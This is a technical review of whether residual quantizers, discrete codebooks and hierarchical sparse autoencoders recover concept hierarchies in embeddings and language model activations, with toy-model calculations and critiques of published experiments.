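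Even without a distraction of this kind, residual quantization captures a broad distinction before a narrow one only if the broad one produces larger differences. A quantizer with two entries makes the broad split rather than any other division into pairs if items are more similar within pairs than across them, the same condition as in the earlier eigenvalue example.

The first split also depends on how common each concept is. Suppose vehicles make up only 1% of the examples in the original toy model. Separating animals from vehicles still leaves an error of 1, but separating dogs from cats and assigning the vehicles to either group leaves a lower error of about 0.65. Level one stops separating animals from vehicles once vehicles fall below roughly 1.6% of the data.

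The number of entries also determines which concepts appear. With K = 4, dog, cat, car and truck each get their own entry at level one, and "animal" never appears. With K = 3, the best level-one entries are either {dog, cat, vehicle} or {animal, car, truck}, so one broad concept shares a level with two narrow ones. Codes on the same level therefore aren't necessarily equally general, and a broad category may be missing because the first codebook had enough entries to represent its members separately.

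Whitening, which Park and colleagues used before measuring right angles, can remove the order. If we rescale the toy vectors so that each coordinate has a variance of 1, all four concepts are equally far apart, and every way of dividing them into two groups gives the same error. The similarity between siblings in Gemma suggests that a large vocabulary would keep some of its clusters after whitening, but a quantizer trained on whitened vectors could still find a different tree from one trained on the originals.

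### Codebooks that depend on the parent

Giving every prefix its own codebook would let each parent have its own children, but the storage grows quickly. With four levels of 256 entries, the last level alone would need more than four billion vectors. Huijben, Douze and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Quantization with Implicit Neural Codebooks*, avoid storing them by training a neural network to generate the entries when needed. Their method, QINCo, computes entry k at level l as

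cₗ(k) = fₗ(x̂ₗ₋₁, bₗ(k))

where x̂ₗ₋₁ is the sum of the entries chosen so far, bₗ(k) is a stored base entry and fₗ is a small network. The base entries start from an ordinary residual quantizer, and the network learns how to adjust them for each partial sum. In the toy model, two base entries could become dog's and cat's offsets after the animal code, and car's and truck's offsets after the vehicle code.

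QINCo's squared error on embeddings of Wikipedia passages was 23% lower than that of ordinary residual quantization with eight codes, and 33% lower with sixteen. Its error on a standard set of image descriptors was 55% lower with eight codes and 75% lower with sixteen. The relative gain was larger at deeper levels, which Huijben and colleagues attribute to remainders differing more between regions as depth increases.

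These results show that a shared codebook fits real embeddings poorly, but the differences between regions may not come from concepts, since regions that varied only in width or orientation would also benefit from their own codebooks. In one comparison on the same processor, the method took about 100 times as long to encode a vector as ordinary residual quantization. It also needs more labels, because a lower-level code stands for a different vector under each prefix. Two levels of 256 codes need 256 + 65,536 labels, whereas a shared codebook would need at most 512 if its codes kept their meaning under every prefix.

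*LESSRec* takes an intermediate approach, in which the earlier codes select one of several stored codebooks. *Tree-VQ* (2026) builds separate branches directly by repeatedly dividing the entries of an existing codebook into two groups. The groups must be the same size, however, and natural categories are rarely so balanced.

### Hyperbolic residual quantization

Another proposal changes the space. The number of categories in a tree can grow exponentially with depth, but the volume of ordinary (Euclidean) space grows only polynomially with distance from the centre. In hyperbolic space, volume grows exponentially too, which leaves more room for the lower branches. Piękos, Kayal and Karatzoglou (2025), in *Hyperbolic Residual Quantization*, use a model of this space in which every point lies inside a ball. With the ball's radius set to 1, the distance between two points is

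d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

The same change in position covers more distance near the edge. Moving outwards from 0 to 0.1 covers about 0.2, while moving from 0.85 to 0.95 covers about 1.15. General concepts can therefore sit near the centre, with many specific ones far apart near the edge. The method uses this distance to find the nearest entry and replaces ordinary subtraction with its hyperbolic counterpart.

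Piękos and colleagues tested hyperbolic residual quantization on 82,115 nouns from WordNet. They trained the codes to bring each noun close to its broader terms, then trained a transformer to translate a noun's codes into those of a broader term. The transformer's top ten answers included a correct one for 78–80% of held-out pairs with hyperbolic codes and 65–74% with Euclidean codes. This shows that hyperbolic codes are better at storing a hierarchy supplied during training, but not that they can discover one.

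Colombo and Ayoughi (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, found a flaw in the method. The result of hyperbolic addition depends on how the terms are grouped, so adding the chosen entries back together doesn't undo the subtractions. Colombo and Ayoughi fixed the order of operations and changed how gradients reach the encoder. In their own WordNet tests, the earlier method scored 62–88% depending on the settings, and the corrected one scored 79–84%. The earlier method's high scores may be partly an artefact of giving more nouns identical codes, which makes the right answer easier to hit.

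Their test on CIFAR-100 is closer to discovery, because the autoencoder was given no labels. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small images in 100 classes, which are sorted into 20 broader groups. Colombo and Ayoughi compared the codes with the broader groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Euclidean codes scored 0.048 and the corrected hyperbolic codes scored 0.087. The relative improvement is large, but both scores are close to chance. The hyperbolic codes also had a 26% higher reconstruction error.

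Image pixels are hard for any method of this kind because colour and lighting may account for more variance than the type of object. Language model activations could be easier. Still, the result shows that residual codes can reconstruct their inputs well but recover very little of a known taxonomy.

### Item codes in recommendation

Residual codes have been tested longest as a description of meaning in recommendation systems. In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, Rajput and colleagues (2023) used an RQ-VAE to turn embeddings of product content into short sequences of codes, then trained a model to generate the codes of the next product a customer would choose. They describe the codes for a catalogue of Amazon beauty products as hierarchical.

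The RQ-VAE codes gave better recommendations than random codes or codes from hashing, which records on which side of several random planes an embedding falls. The comparison with random codes shows that giving similar products similar codes helps, and the comparison with hashing shows that learned groups work better than arbitrary ones. Neither comparison isolates the benefit of going from coarse to fine. To measure that, one could cluster the same embeddings several times independently, without subtracting anything between rounds, and use the cluster numbers as codes.

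Recommendation accuracy is also an insensitive measure of how meaningful the codes are. Piękos and colleagues included random codes in their own tests, where the RQ-VAE had no access to product categories. On film ratings, the top ten recommendations included the correct film 23.5% of the time with random codes, 25.1% with Euclidean residual codes and 25.5% with hyperbolic ones. The spread across repeated runs was 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. On beauty products, the figures were 3.9%, 4.8% and 5.0%. A model can evidently learn much of what it needs from purchase histories, even when the codes carry no meaning.

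### Coarse-to-fine text

In *Next-Concept Modeling*, Kumbong, Khare and colleagues (2026) apply residual quantization to text. Their encoder turns a passage of 128 tokens into 128 vectors. The version they examined most closely has 12 levels, ranging from a single code for the whole passage at the first level to one code per token at the last. At each level, the quantizer shrinks the remainder to the required number of vectors, finds the nearest codebook entry for each, stretches the result back to 128 vectors, and subtracts it from the remainder. A transformer generates new text one level at a time, predicting each level's codes from the sum of the earlier ones.

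The codes recover between 98.8% and 100% of tokens on held-out data. The full system generates text 10 to 31 times faster than the leading diffusion language models of similar size, at comparable or better quality. Residual codes can therefore describe language accurately, but good reconstruction and fast generation don't require the levels to match a taxonomy.

To see what the coarse levels contain, Kumbong and colleagues encoded short children's stories, kept the codes of the first three levels and regenerated the other nine. One original was about a girl who wraps herself in a leaf to keep warm and finds a box of wraps that begin to move. The two new versions kept the cold weather, the box and a moving garment, but the leaf became a scarf in one and a sweater in the other. When they mixed the coarse codes of two stories, the output combined details of both.

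These examples suggest that the early codes hold the outline of a story. But "coarse" here mainly means shared across a long stretch of text, because the early levels have only a few codes for the whole passage. This is different from the way "animal" is more general than "dog". In another example, which kept the original's coarse codes, the girl became a cat named Lily, but the box and the surprise of a moving object remained, so the coarse codes preserved the plot better than the kind of character.

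The evidence is a few examples, and the stories are formulaic enough that two unrelated ones may share an outline. Comparing each new version with stories generated from another passage's coarse codes would show how much of the resemblance comes from the codes. The number of levels doesn't seem to reflect any natural layering of meaning. Text quality kept improving as Kumbong and colleagues increased the number of levels from 4 to 8, 16 and 32, with smaller gains each time, although some of that improvement may come from the additional generation steps.

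## Quantized autoencoders trained on language model activations

Researchers can train a quantizer on the activations of an existing language model, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. The quantizer represents each activation as a code or a short sequence of codes. Of the methods in this section, only residual quantization orders these codes from coarse to fine, and it is the least documented. The better documented methods use a single codebook, so they can show whether discrete codes are useful but not whether concepts are nested.

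### RQAE

The code repository for the residual quantization autoencoder (RQAE) describes it as "a model architecture to interpret LLMs" and links to a longer explanation. The description doesn't name the language model, the layer, the size of the codebooks or the training text, and it reports no results. There also seems to be no independent evaluation. RQAE is therefore a proposal that doesn't yet provide evidence that activations are hierarchical or that residual codes describe them better than sparse autoencoders do.

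In the toy model, every dog receives the animal code at level one. This is an advantage over a sparse autoencoder, whose animal latent fails to activate on dogs when absorption occurs. But the user of a residual quantizer has to decide which codes make up a feature before labeling it, while a sparse autoencoder provides a list of latents to label.

Single codes are a poor choice for labeling, since the toy quantizer's shared second codebook gives dog the same code as a vehicle. Prefixes avoid this problem, but their number grows quickly with depth. With 256 entries per level, there are 65,536 possible two-code prefixes and about 16.8 million three-code prefixes. A sample of 100 million tokens would average about 1,500 examples per two-code prefix, but only about six per three-code prefix. Some prefixes would be much more common than others, and the rare ones, where we would expect the narrowest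 concepts, would often have too few examples to label.

A feature could also be a group of prefixes. This would help when context determines the first code and splits "animal" between several branches. But choosing the group would require labels or another clustering step, so the hierarchy would no longer come from the codes alone.

### Codebooks inside the network

Tamkin and colleagues (2023) changed the language model itself, with a method called codebook features. According to *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?*, a 2024 forum post, they inserted a quantizer between the layers of an existing transformer and trained it there. Most codes appeared rarely, so the texts in which a code appeared gave a rough idea of what it did.

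Tamkin and colleagues also replaced codes while the network was generating text. When they inserted a code associated with a topic, the generated text included that topic naturally, and they used a simple classifier to measure how often this succeeded. This is better evidence than a list of matching texts because it shows that the code affects the later layers.

Putting the quantizer inside the network also limits what can pass through it. If it chooses one of 1,024 codes, it passes on at most 10 bits, and small differences between activations that share a code are lost. The forum post describes this as preventing neurons from "smuggling" information between layers. An autoencoder trained on stored activations doesn't impose this limit, because the original network still uses everything the autoencoder leaves out.

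The drawback is that the codes describe the modified network. The original may have organised its activations differently, even if both produce similar text. This happened in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, which learned the same mapping but arranged the items differently.

The topic experiment tests individual codes and doesn't test nesting. Inserting a code for football would probably also make general sports words more common, but texts about football contain those words anyway, so this wouldn't show that the network has a separate, broader code for sport.

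### Thirteen codes per prompt

The forum post's own experiment left the network unchanged and used a VQ-VAE, the single-codebook version of an RQ-VAE, to compress stored activations from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. The aim was to find a circuit, the set of components that carries out a particular task, without inspecting each component by hand.

The task was indirect object identification. For example, if John and Mary went to the store and Mary gave a bottle of milk to someone, the model should predict "John". The author collected 500 examples and 500 negative examples, then used 800 for training and 200 for validation. For each prompt, the author recorded the residual stream at 13 points, starting with the embedding (the vector that enters the first layer). The VQ-VAE replaced the 768 numbers in each recording with one code.

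The author then trained decision trees, which classify an example by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from their 13 codes:

| Input to the decision tree | Maximum depth | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The codes as numbers | 17 | 93.5% |
| The codes as numbers | 2 | 93% |
| A separate yes-or-no input for each code | 6 | 100% |

The shallow tree used only the code from the last layer. If the test set was the 200 validation prompts, it made just one more mistake than the deep tree. But both trees split on whether a code's number was above some threshold, and these numbers are arbitrary labels, so renumbering the codebook could change the result. The author recognised this and gave the third tree a separate input for each code at each layer.

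The third tree has depth six, so it applies at most six tests to any one prompt. Different prompts can lead to different tests, though, and the whole tree can contain up to 63 of them. The post therefore overstates the result when it says this depth means that six codes are enough to identify the task.

The high accuracy is also weak evidence that quantization helps. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, had already shown that a straight line could separate the two groups of last-layer activations. A linear classifier would probably have done well without any codes. It is useful that the VQ-VAE preserved this distinction, but the distinction was already easy to see in the original activations.

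One commenter asked for the missing comparisons with a naive baseline and a sparse autoencoder, and for a test on prompts unlike the training data. The commenter had tried something similar to detect lies in unfamiliar data, without great results, but said that no method worked well in that setting. The author agreed that the method's ability to identify circuits needed proper measurement, but objected to calling the result overfitting, because the VQ-VAE was trained without labels and its training and test errors were similar. This is a fair defence against the charge of overfitting, but it doesn't show that the codes would work on other tasks.

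### Codes that may not mean anything

The author then tried to find out what individual codes represented. Code 459 appeared in over 40% of the positive examples. To see whether the common codes corresponded to different kinds of prompt, the author turned the prompts into vectors with a separate text-embedding model and trained a classifier to predict the code from the vector. The classifier had six codes to choose from and was right 40% of the time.

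The post compares this with chance, which would be about 17% if the six codes were equally common, but they weren't. If code 459 was one of the six and the test used the positive examples, always guessing 459 would have scored at least as well, so the classifier may have learned nothing about what distinguishes the codes.

The author considered whether the codebook had too many entries, and left open whether the codes recorded something the embeddings would miss, such as which name came first. If the codebook was too large, the VQ-VAE may have split a single state of the model into several arbitrary pieces. The lower levels of a residual quantizer could do the same, because they keep dividing the data even when no meaningful distinctions remain. A person who saw several codes beneath "indirect object task" might take them for subtypes of the task when they are only neighbouring regions of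 the activation space.

### From codes to a circuit

*Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* describes a search for a circuit that worked backwards through the layers. A decision tree identified the code that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Another tree then looked for the codes in the previous layer that best predicted that code, and so on towards the first layer. The paper describes the result as "quite close" to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022, and calls this impressive because the process was unsupervised.

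However, it was only partly unsupervised. The VQ-VAE used no labels, but the first decision tree required labels showing which prompts were positive. The comparison with the known circuit is also rough. Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of attention heads, while each code covers the whole residual stream at one layer, so the codes can identify a layer but not which of its 12 heads are involved. The author was working on a version for individual heads.

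A more basic problem is that the residual stream is a running total. The activation after layer 8 is the activation after layer 7 plus whatever layer 8 added, so the code at layer 7 could predict the code at layer 8 even if layer 8 did nothing relevant to the task. The author came to think that quantizing the running total was a mistake, and suggested quantizing what each attention block and MLP adds, or the difference between consecutive activations. Even then, showing that one code predicts another wouldn't show that it causes it. A better test would change an activation so that it received a different code, then check whether the later codes and the model's answer changed as they should if the proposed circuit is right.

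Each of the 13 codes describes a complete activation at a different layer, whereas in residual quantization each code describes the remainder left by the earlier codes for the same activation. The 13 codes therefore don't form a path through a concept tree. If two prompts share their first five codes and then diverge, the model's states were similar in the early layers and became less so, but the shared codes don't represent a broader concept that includes both prompts.

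### One codebook across layers

*Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* gives every layer its own code. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) instead addresses the repetition between layers. Because the residual stream copies and mixes information from layer to layer, someone analyzing one layer can mistake information carried over from an earlier layer for something new. The paper's method, CLVQ-VAE, uses a quantized autoencoder to find discrete concepts across layers.

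*Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, a plain-language account from the Quebec AI institute Mila, gives another reason for using discrete concepts. Existing tools can split one idea, such as positive sentiment in a film review, into an unknown number of pieces with nearly the same meaning, like "great", "awesome" and "superb". Researchers then have to combine the pieces by hand or choose an arbitrary cutoff for merging them. CLVQ-VAE is meant to avoid this by sorting a language model's internal states into a fixed set of concepts.

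This problem is feature splitting, and it is a nuisance for someone who wants to know whether a review is positive. But a concept hierarchy should keep both levels, with "positive sentiment" as the parent and narrower kinds of praise beneath it. A single codebook has only one level of detail in each part of the space, and that level depends on the number of entries. Someone therefore still has to choose a cutoff, in this case the number of entries, even if the method no longer needs a rule for merging pieces.

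When codebooks of several sizes are trained on the same activations, the regions of a larger codebook can nest inside those of a smaller one even if the data contain no categories. Suppose the activations are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best codebook with two entries divides them at 0.5, and the best one with four entries divides them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so each of the four regions lies within one of the two. The best codebook with three entries divides them at 1/3 and 2/3, so its middle region falls half on each side of 0.5. Because the nesting depends on which codebook sizes are chosen, it would need a comparison with structureless data before it could count as evidence of a concept hierarchy.

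### Latents that are either on or off

A binary autoencoder also makes the description discrete. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a list of latents, but each is either 0 or 1. Several can be 1 at once, so separate latents can represent "dog", "plural" and "start of a sentence" in the same activation, rather than a single code having to represent them all.

Binary latents are easier to label automatically. *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?* describes a method from Cunningham and colleagues (2023) in which a language model reads texts that activate a latent, proposes an explanation and predicts how strongly the latent will fire on other texts. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Language models handle numbers unreliably, so a poor score may reflect the model's trouble with numbers rather than a bad latent.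 With binary latents, the model only has to predict whether the latent is on.

Binary latents also allow a better test of nesting than code prefixes, which pass the implication test automatically. A binary "dog" latent can be on while the "animal" latent is off, so it is evidence of nesting if "animal" is on nearly every time "dog" is, provided that "animal" isn't on for nearly everything else too.

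However, making the latents binary doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. A dog latent that includes the animal direction can reconstruct a dog by itself, so a penalty on the number of active latents still favours it.

Concepts that vary in strength cause a further problem. If "animal" can appear at strengths of 2, 4 and 6, two binary latents with lengths of 2 and 4 can reconstruct it exactly, using the first alone, the second alone, or both. But neither latent is on for every animal. Someone looking for a single parent latent would conclude that it was missing, even though at least one of the two latents is on exactly when the concept is present.

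### What discrete codes gain and lose

The best argument for discrete codes is that they remove the need to decide when a latent counts as active. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a parent latent for animals that fires at 4 on half of the dogs in a sample and at 0.3 on the rest. All the dogs activate it if any positive value counts, but only half do if the threshold is 0.5. The same autoencoder can therefore pass or fail a test of whether "dog" implies "animal", depending on a threshold that has nothing to do with its training. With codes, one can count how often each combination occurs, and two researchers with the same quantizer will get the same numbers.

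The quantizer still has a threshold, which is fixed during training. In the toy model, the boundary between the two level-one codes lies where the first coordinate is zero. Activations with first coordinates of 0.1 and −0.1 get different codes although they are almost identical, while those with 0.1 and 8 get the same code. Counting codes therefore gives equal weight to a barely detectable animal and an unmistakable one. Recording each activation's distance from the nearest boundary would show which assignments are uncertain, but people would again have to interpret a continuous number.

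Editing is similarly limited, because a person can only swap one code for another, whereas they can turn a sparse autoencoder's latent up or down by any amount. Swapping codes was enough to introduce a topic in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment, but it would be less suitable for making a text slightly more formal, unless the codebook had entries for several degrees of formality.

Single codebooks do worst when a token has many properties at once. Suppose a token can have any combination of ten independent properties, and each property it has adds a vector perpendicular to the others. A single codebook needs an entry for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only ten latents.

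A residual quantizer can handle this case with ten levels, each with two entries, the zero vector and the vector for one property. At each level the nearest entry is the property's vector if the property is present and the zero vector if it isn't, so the quantizer reconstructs every combination exactly from 20 stored vectors. But these properties aren't nested. The levels could come in any order, and each order would produce a different tree of prefixes. An RQAE could therefore reconstruct activations very accurately because their properties combine freely, rather than because they form a taxonomy.

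The size of sparse autoencoders is a weaker argument for quantization. The commenter on the forum post thought that VQ-VAEs would scale better because sparse autoencoders have eight times as many parameters as the model they interpret. The author replied that sparse autoencoders don't have to be that large, and reported good results on similar problems from dictionaries with fewer latents than the activations had dimensions. Larger dictionaries encourage feature splitting, which the author didn't want when looking for general behaviours. A small dictionary is less suitable for finding hierarchies, since it may leave out the child concepts.

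### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether residual codes for language model activations recover a known taxonomy without being trained on it. Piękos and colleagues come close with their WordNet experiment, but they supplied the hierarchy during training. A test without that supervision would be fairly simple to run on a small open model. Researchers would train a residual quantizer on activations from ordinary text, collect the codes for words in WordNet, and check whether related words share longer prefixes than unrelated words.

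One way to score this is with triples such as dog, cat and car. A triple scores 1 if dog shares a longer prefix with cat than with car, 0 if the reverse is true, and 0.5 for a tie. In the toy model, every such triple scores 1.

The score would also expose the problem of variance unrelated to meaning. Return to the version of the toy model in which level one separates two contexts and level two separates animals from vehicles. Take a dog in the first context, and let the cat and the car each appear in either context with equal probability:

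| Cat's context | Car's context | Codes dog shares with cat | Codes dog shares with car | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First | Second | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | First | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average score is 0.625, even though the second code identifies animals perfectly. Averaging each word's activations over many contexts before training the quantizer would bring the score back to 1 in the toy model. But the codes would then describe each word's average activation rather than the activations the language model uses, so it would be best to report both versions.

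Shuffling the code sequences among the words would give a baseline score of about 0.5, and comparing the real score with it would show whether the codes contain any information about the categories. Almost any sensible clustering method should score higher than this baseline, because related words tend to have similar vectors.

Nested k-means is a much harder baseline to beat. It divides the activations into K groups, then divides each group separately into K smaller ones. If the residual quantizer works directly on activations and learns one level at a time, its first level is the same k-means clustering. Subtracting each group's average before the second level doesn't change the distances between the group's members, so the only real difference is that the residual quantizer has to use the same second codebook for every group.

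Nested k-means can use the same offsets in every group, so with the best possible codebooks, its reconstruction error at level two can't be higher than with a shared codebook. In the toy model, separate codebooks reduced the error from 0.5 to 0. Lower error doesn't guarantee a better match with WordNet, but it is hard to see why a shared codebook would find better subcategories when the groups have plenty of data. A shared codebook might help when some groups are small, because patterns learned from larger groups could also apply to them.

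The comparison should therefore include a separate score for triples whose words share a first code, such as sparrow, robin and trout within an animal group. Otherwise, the two methods could look equally good only because their first levels are identical. If the quantizer has a learned encoder, researchers should also run nested k-means on the encoder's output, since an improvement might come from the encoder rather than the residual codes.

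Matching nested k-means below the first level would be a good result for residual quantization. With 256 entries at each of three levels, residual quantization stores 768 vectors, while nested k-means stores about 16.8 million. If nested k-means did clearly better, the shared codebooks would be losing part of the hierarchy, and codebooks that depend on the parent would be worth their extra parameters. If neither method did much better than shuffled codes, the broad categories probably account for too little of the variance at that layer for either method to find them, even if a probe trained on labels could.

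## Sparse autoencoders designed to recover hierarchy

Residual quantization always produces a tree, whether or not the activations contain one. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is more flexible because its latents vary in strength and combine freely, but training can lead a dog latent to absorb the animal latent. Several newer autoencoders keep the flexible latents and change the training so that broad and narrow latents can coexist. Some also record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one.

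### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once. The smallest dictionary contains the first few latents, the next one contains those and some more, and the largest contains all of them, like Russian nesting dolls. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and M is the list of dictionary sizes, the loss is

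L(x) = Σ_{m∈M} ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α·L_aux

where L_aux is an extra term that revives latents that have stopped firing. An ordinary sparse autoencoder has only the error of the largest dictionary. The additional errors mean that the first latents have to approximate the activation without help from the later ones.

The toy model shows why this protects the animal latent. Suppose the small dictionary has only an animal latent, the large one adds a dog latent, and the input is a dog at (4, 1, 0). The small dictionary's squared error is 1 if the animal latent fires at 4, but 17 if absorption has silenced that latent, leaving nothing reconstructed. The large dictionary reconstructs the dog exactly in both cases, so absorption adds 16 to the loss. With λ = 0.5, it would reduce an L1 penalty by only 0.44.

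This protection depends on the size of the small dictionary. If it has two latents, the best choices for the four toy concepts are "animal" and "vehicle". If it has four, it can give dog, cat, car and truck a latent each and reconstruct them all exactly, so "animal" never appears. The same thing happened when the first codebook of a residual quantizer had four entries. Bussmann and colleagues tried both fixed sizes and sizes drawn at random during training. Random sizes avoid fixing one set of levels in advance.

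The first test of the method used synthetic activations built from a tree of features, in which a child appeared only with its parent. When a child was present, the parent latents became inactive in an ordinary autoencoder but stayed active in the Matryoshka autoencoder. The Matryoshka autoencoder's decoder directions also closely matched the true feature directions.

They also found absorption in a four-layer transformer trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because that name now had its own latent.

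On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues report much less absorption than in ordinary autoencoders, with slightly worse reconstruction and a modest increase in training time. *C2R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) measured the same trade-off over five training runs on layer 12 of this model, with 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active. Matryoshka training reduced the absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.036 and a reconstruction score from 0.962 to 0.960. A score of 1 means the model's output is unchanged, and 0 means it is as far off as when the activation is replaced with zeros. The shortfall from a perfect score grew by only about 6%, which seems acceptable for removing four-fifths of the absorption.

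The result is still a list of latents rather than a tree. It doesn't record that "dog" belongs under "animal", so researchers have to work out such links afterwards from which latents fire together. The links may also differ between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the nested loss doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear each time.

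### Hedging in the small dictionaries

A small dictionary has room for few latents, which is the condition that causes hedging. In the earlier example of a parent f₁ in 25% of inputs and a child f₂ in a fifth of those, a single latent did best along f₁ + 0.24f₂. Now suppose that this latent is the small dictionary and that a larger dictionary adds one for the child. Let the parent latent point at an angle θ from f₁ towards f₂, and ignore the sparsity penalty. With the best possible child latent, the average errors are:

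- Small dictionary: 0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)
- Large dictionary: 0.20 sin²θ

The term 0.20 sin²θ comes from inputs that contain only the parent. The child latent can't correct this error because it would need a negative activation. The large dictionary's error is lowest at θ = 0, but the sum of the two errors is lowest when tan 2θ = 0.25. The parent latent then points along f₁ + 0.12f₂, so nested training only halves the hedging.

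Giving the small dictionary's error less weight would reduce hedging further but weaken the protection against absorption. In the toy model, the parent "animal" accounts for most of each activation, so the weight could fall to about 3% before absorption gave a lower loss. If the parent made up only a small part of the activation, the weight could not fall nearly as far.

### Parents that switch on their children

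Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. A top-level dictionary holds the parents, and each parent has its own small autoencoder for its children, which runs only when the parent is active. Machine learning researchers call this arrangement a mixture of experts. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ ( zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ·SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) )

The sum runs over the k active parents. Parent j adds its direction dⱼ with strength zⱼ. The matrix Vⱼ reduces the activation to four or eight numbers, SAEⱼ keeps the strongest child, and Uⱼ converts the result back to full size. In the toy model, the animal parent would have a subspace containing the second coordinate, with children for dog's and cat's offsets. Giving each parent its own codebook in this way reconstructed all four concepts exactly.

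Without a further loss term, the parent could serve only as a switch for its child, contributing nothing to the reconstruction of a dog while the child supplied all of (4, 1, 0). Muchane and colleagues therefore add 0.1 times the squared error of the parents' reconstruction alone. In this example, a parent that contributes nothing adds 1.7 to the loss, whereas one that supplies (4, 0, 0) adds 0.1. A second penalty discourages one parent's encoder from responding to another parent's direction. They aren't sure that this penalty makes the parents more meaningful, but it does reduce the number of latents that never fire.

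They trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. A version with 64 children per parent reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary top-k autoencoder that needed four times as much compute to run. The hierarchical version needed less compute because it evaluated the children of only 32 parents for each token.

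The hierarchical autoencoder can be less sparse than the ordinary one, because each active parent can have one active child. It describes a token with up to 64 numbers, while the ordinary one uses 32. These extra numbers may explain part of the hierarchical autoencoder's better reconstruction at a given dictionary size. An ordinary autoencoder with k = 64 would be a fairer baseline.

On the first-letter task, absorption was lower than in the ordinary autoencoder and grew more slowly with dictionary size. The parents also depended less on the language of the text. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 of the 16 latents appeared in only one version, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder. The reductions were similar for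 the other language pairs.

The children are often related to their parent without being kinds of it. One parent fires on text about marriage and has children for marriage, engagement and divorce, but divorce is not a kind of marriage. Another represents the Bay Area and has a child for Stanford. Such groups could help someone browse a dictionary by topic. But a child can never fire without its parent in this design, so the implication test can't distinguish these groups from real taxonomies.

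### Matching pursuit

An ordinary encoder calculates all its latents in a single step from the same activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace this step with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It starts with the activation as the remainder r, after subtracting a learned constant, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent whose direction Dⱼ has the largest dot product with r.
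2. Set that latent's activation to the dot product, zⱼ = Dⱼ·r.
3. Subtract zⱼDⱼ from r.

Since Dⱼ has length 1, its dot product with the new remainder is zⱼ − zⱼ = 0. The next latent therefore has to fit a remainder that is perpendicular to Dⱼ. The remainder needn't be perpendicular to directions chosen earlier, though Costa and colleagues found that it usually nearly was.

They designed the method for a geometry they call conditional orthogonality. Each latent's direction belongs to a level of a hierarchy, and directions from different levels must be perpendicular:

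Dᵢ·Dⱼ = 0 whenever i and j are on different levels

Directions on the same level can have any angle between them. The toy model satisfies this condition if the lower level holds the four offsets rather than complete vectors such as the one for dog.

Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on 20 synthetic concepts arranged in two levels, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the two levels separate but made sibling directions too dissimilar. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the sibling similarities, though its results also deteriorated when siblings were very similar. The data satisfied conditional orthogonality by design, so the experiment shows that the method works when this assumption holds, but doesn't show that language models meet it.

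Matching pursuit also does not remove the incentive for absorption. Suppose a dictionary contains an animal latent and a dog latent that has absorbed the animal direction. The activation for a dog has a dot product of 4 with the animal latent and about 4.12 with the dog latent, so the algorithm chooses the dog latent, reconstructs the input in one step and never activates the animal latent. When the number of steps is limited, absorption therefore frees a step for another feature.

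*Tree SAE* compares four kinds of autoencoder, each with about 24,000 latents, on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, and the results support this concern. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best, but it had considerably worse absorption and splitting than an ordinary top-k autoencoder, and its latents scored lower on an automated test of interpretability.

Costa and colleagues' main experiments used vision and vision-language models. In all four models for which they report the comparison, matching pursuit explained more variance than the alternatives with the same number of active latents. The complete dictionary contained many similar directions, but the latents chosen for any one input were more distinct. In models that process both images and captions, ordinary autoencoders mostly learned latents for one or the other, whereas matching pursuit learned more latents that responded to both.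 These advantages don't establish that the latents form a taxonomy. Costa and colleagues say they built the method to study a particular geometry, not to offer a superior autoencoder.

### The same loop with free coefficients

Matching pursuit follows the same loop as residual quantization, except that it scales each direction to fit before subtracting it. For example, a strong example of a dog might be at (5, 1, 0). A quantizer with an animal entry at (4, 0, 0) leaves (1, 1, 0), which still contains some of the animal direction. Matching pursuit subtracts (5, 0, 0) and leaves only dog's offset, (0, 1, 0). Variation in a parent's strength therefore doesn't use capacity meant for its children.

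However, the quantizer's order is more stable because each level has its own codebook. Matching pursuit searches the whole dictionary at every step and chooses whichever latent is largest in that input. For an activation of (0.5, 1, 0), it would choose dog's offset first and "animal" second. A latent's position in matching pursuit's sequence therefore isn't a reliable guide to how general it is.

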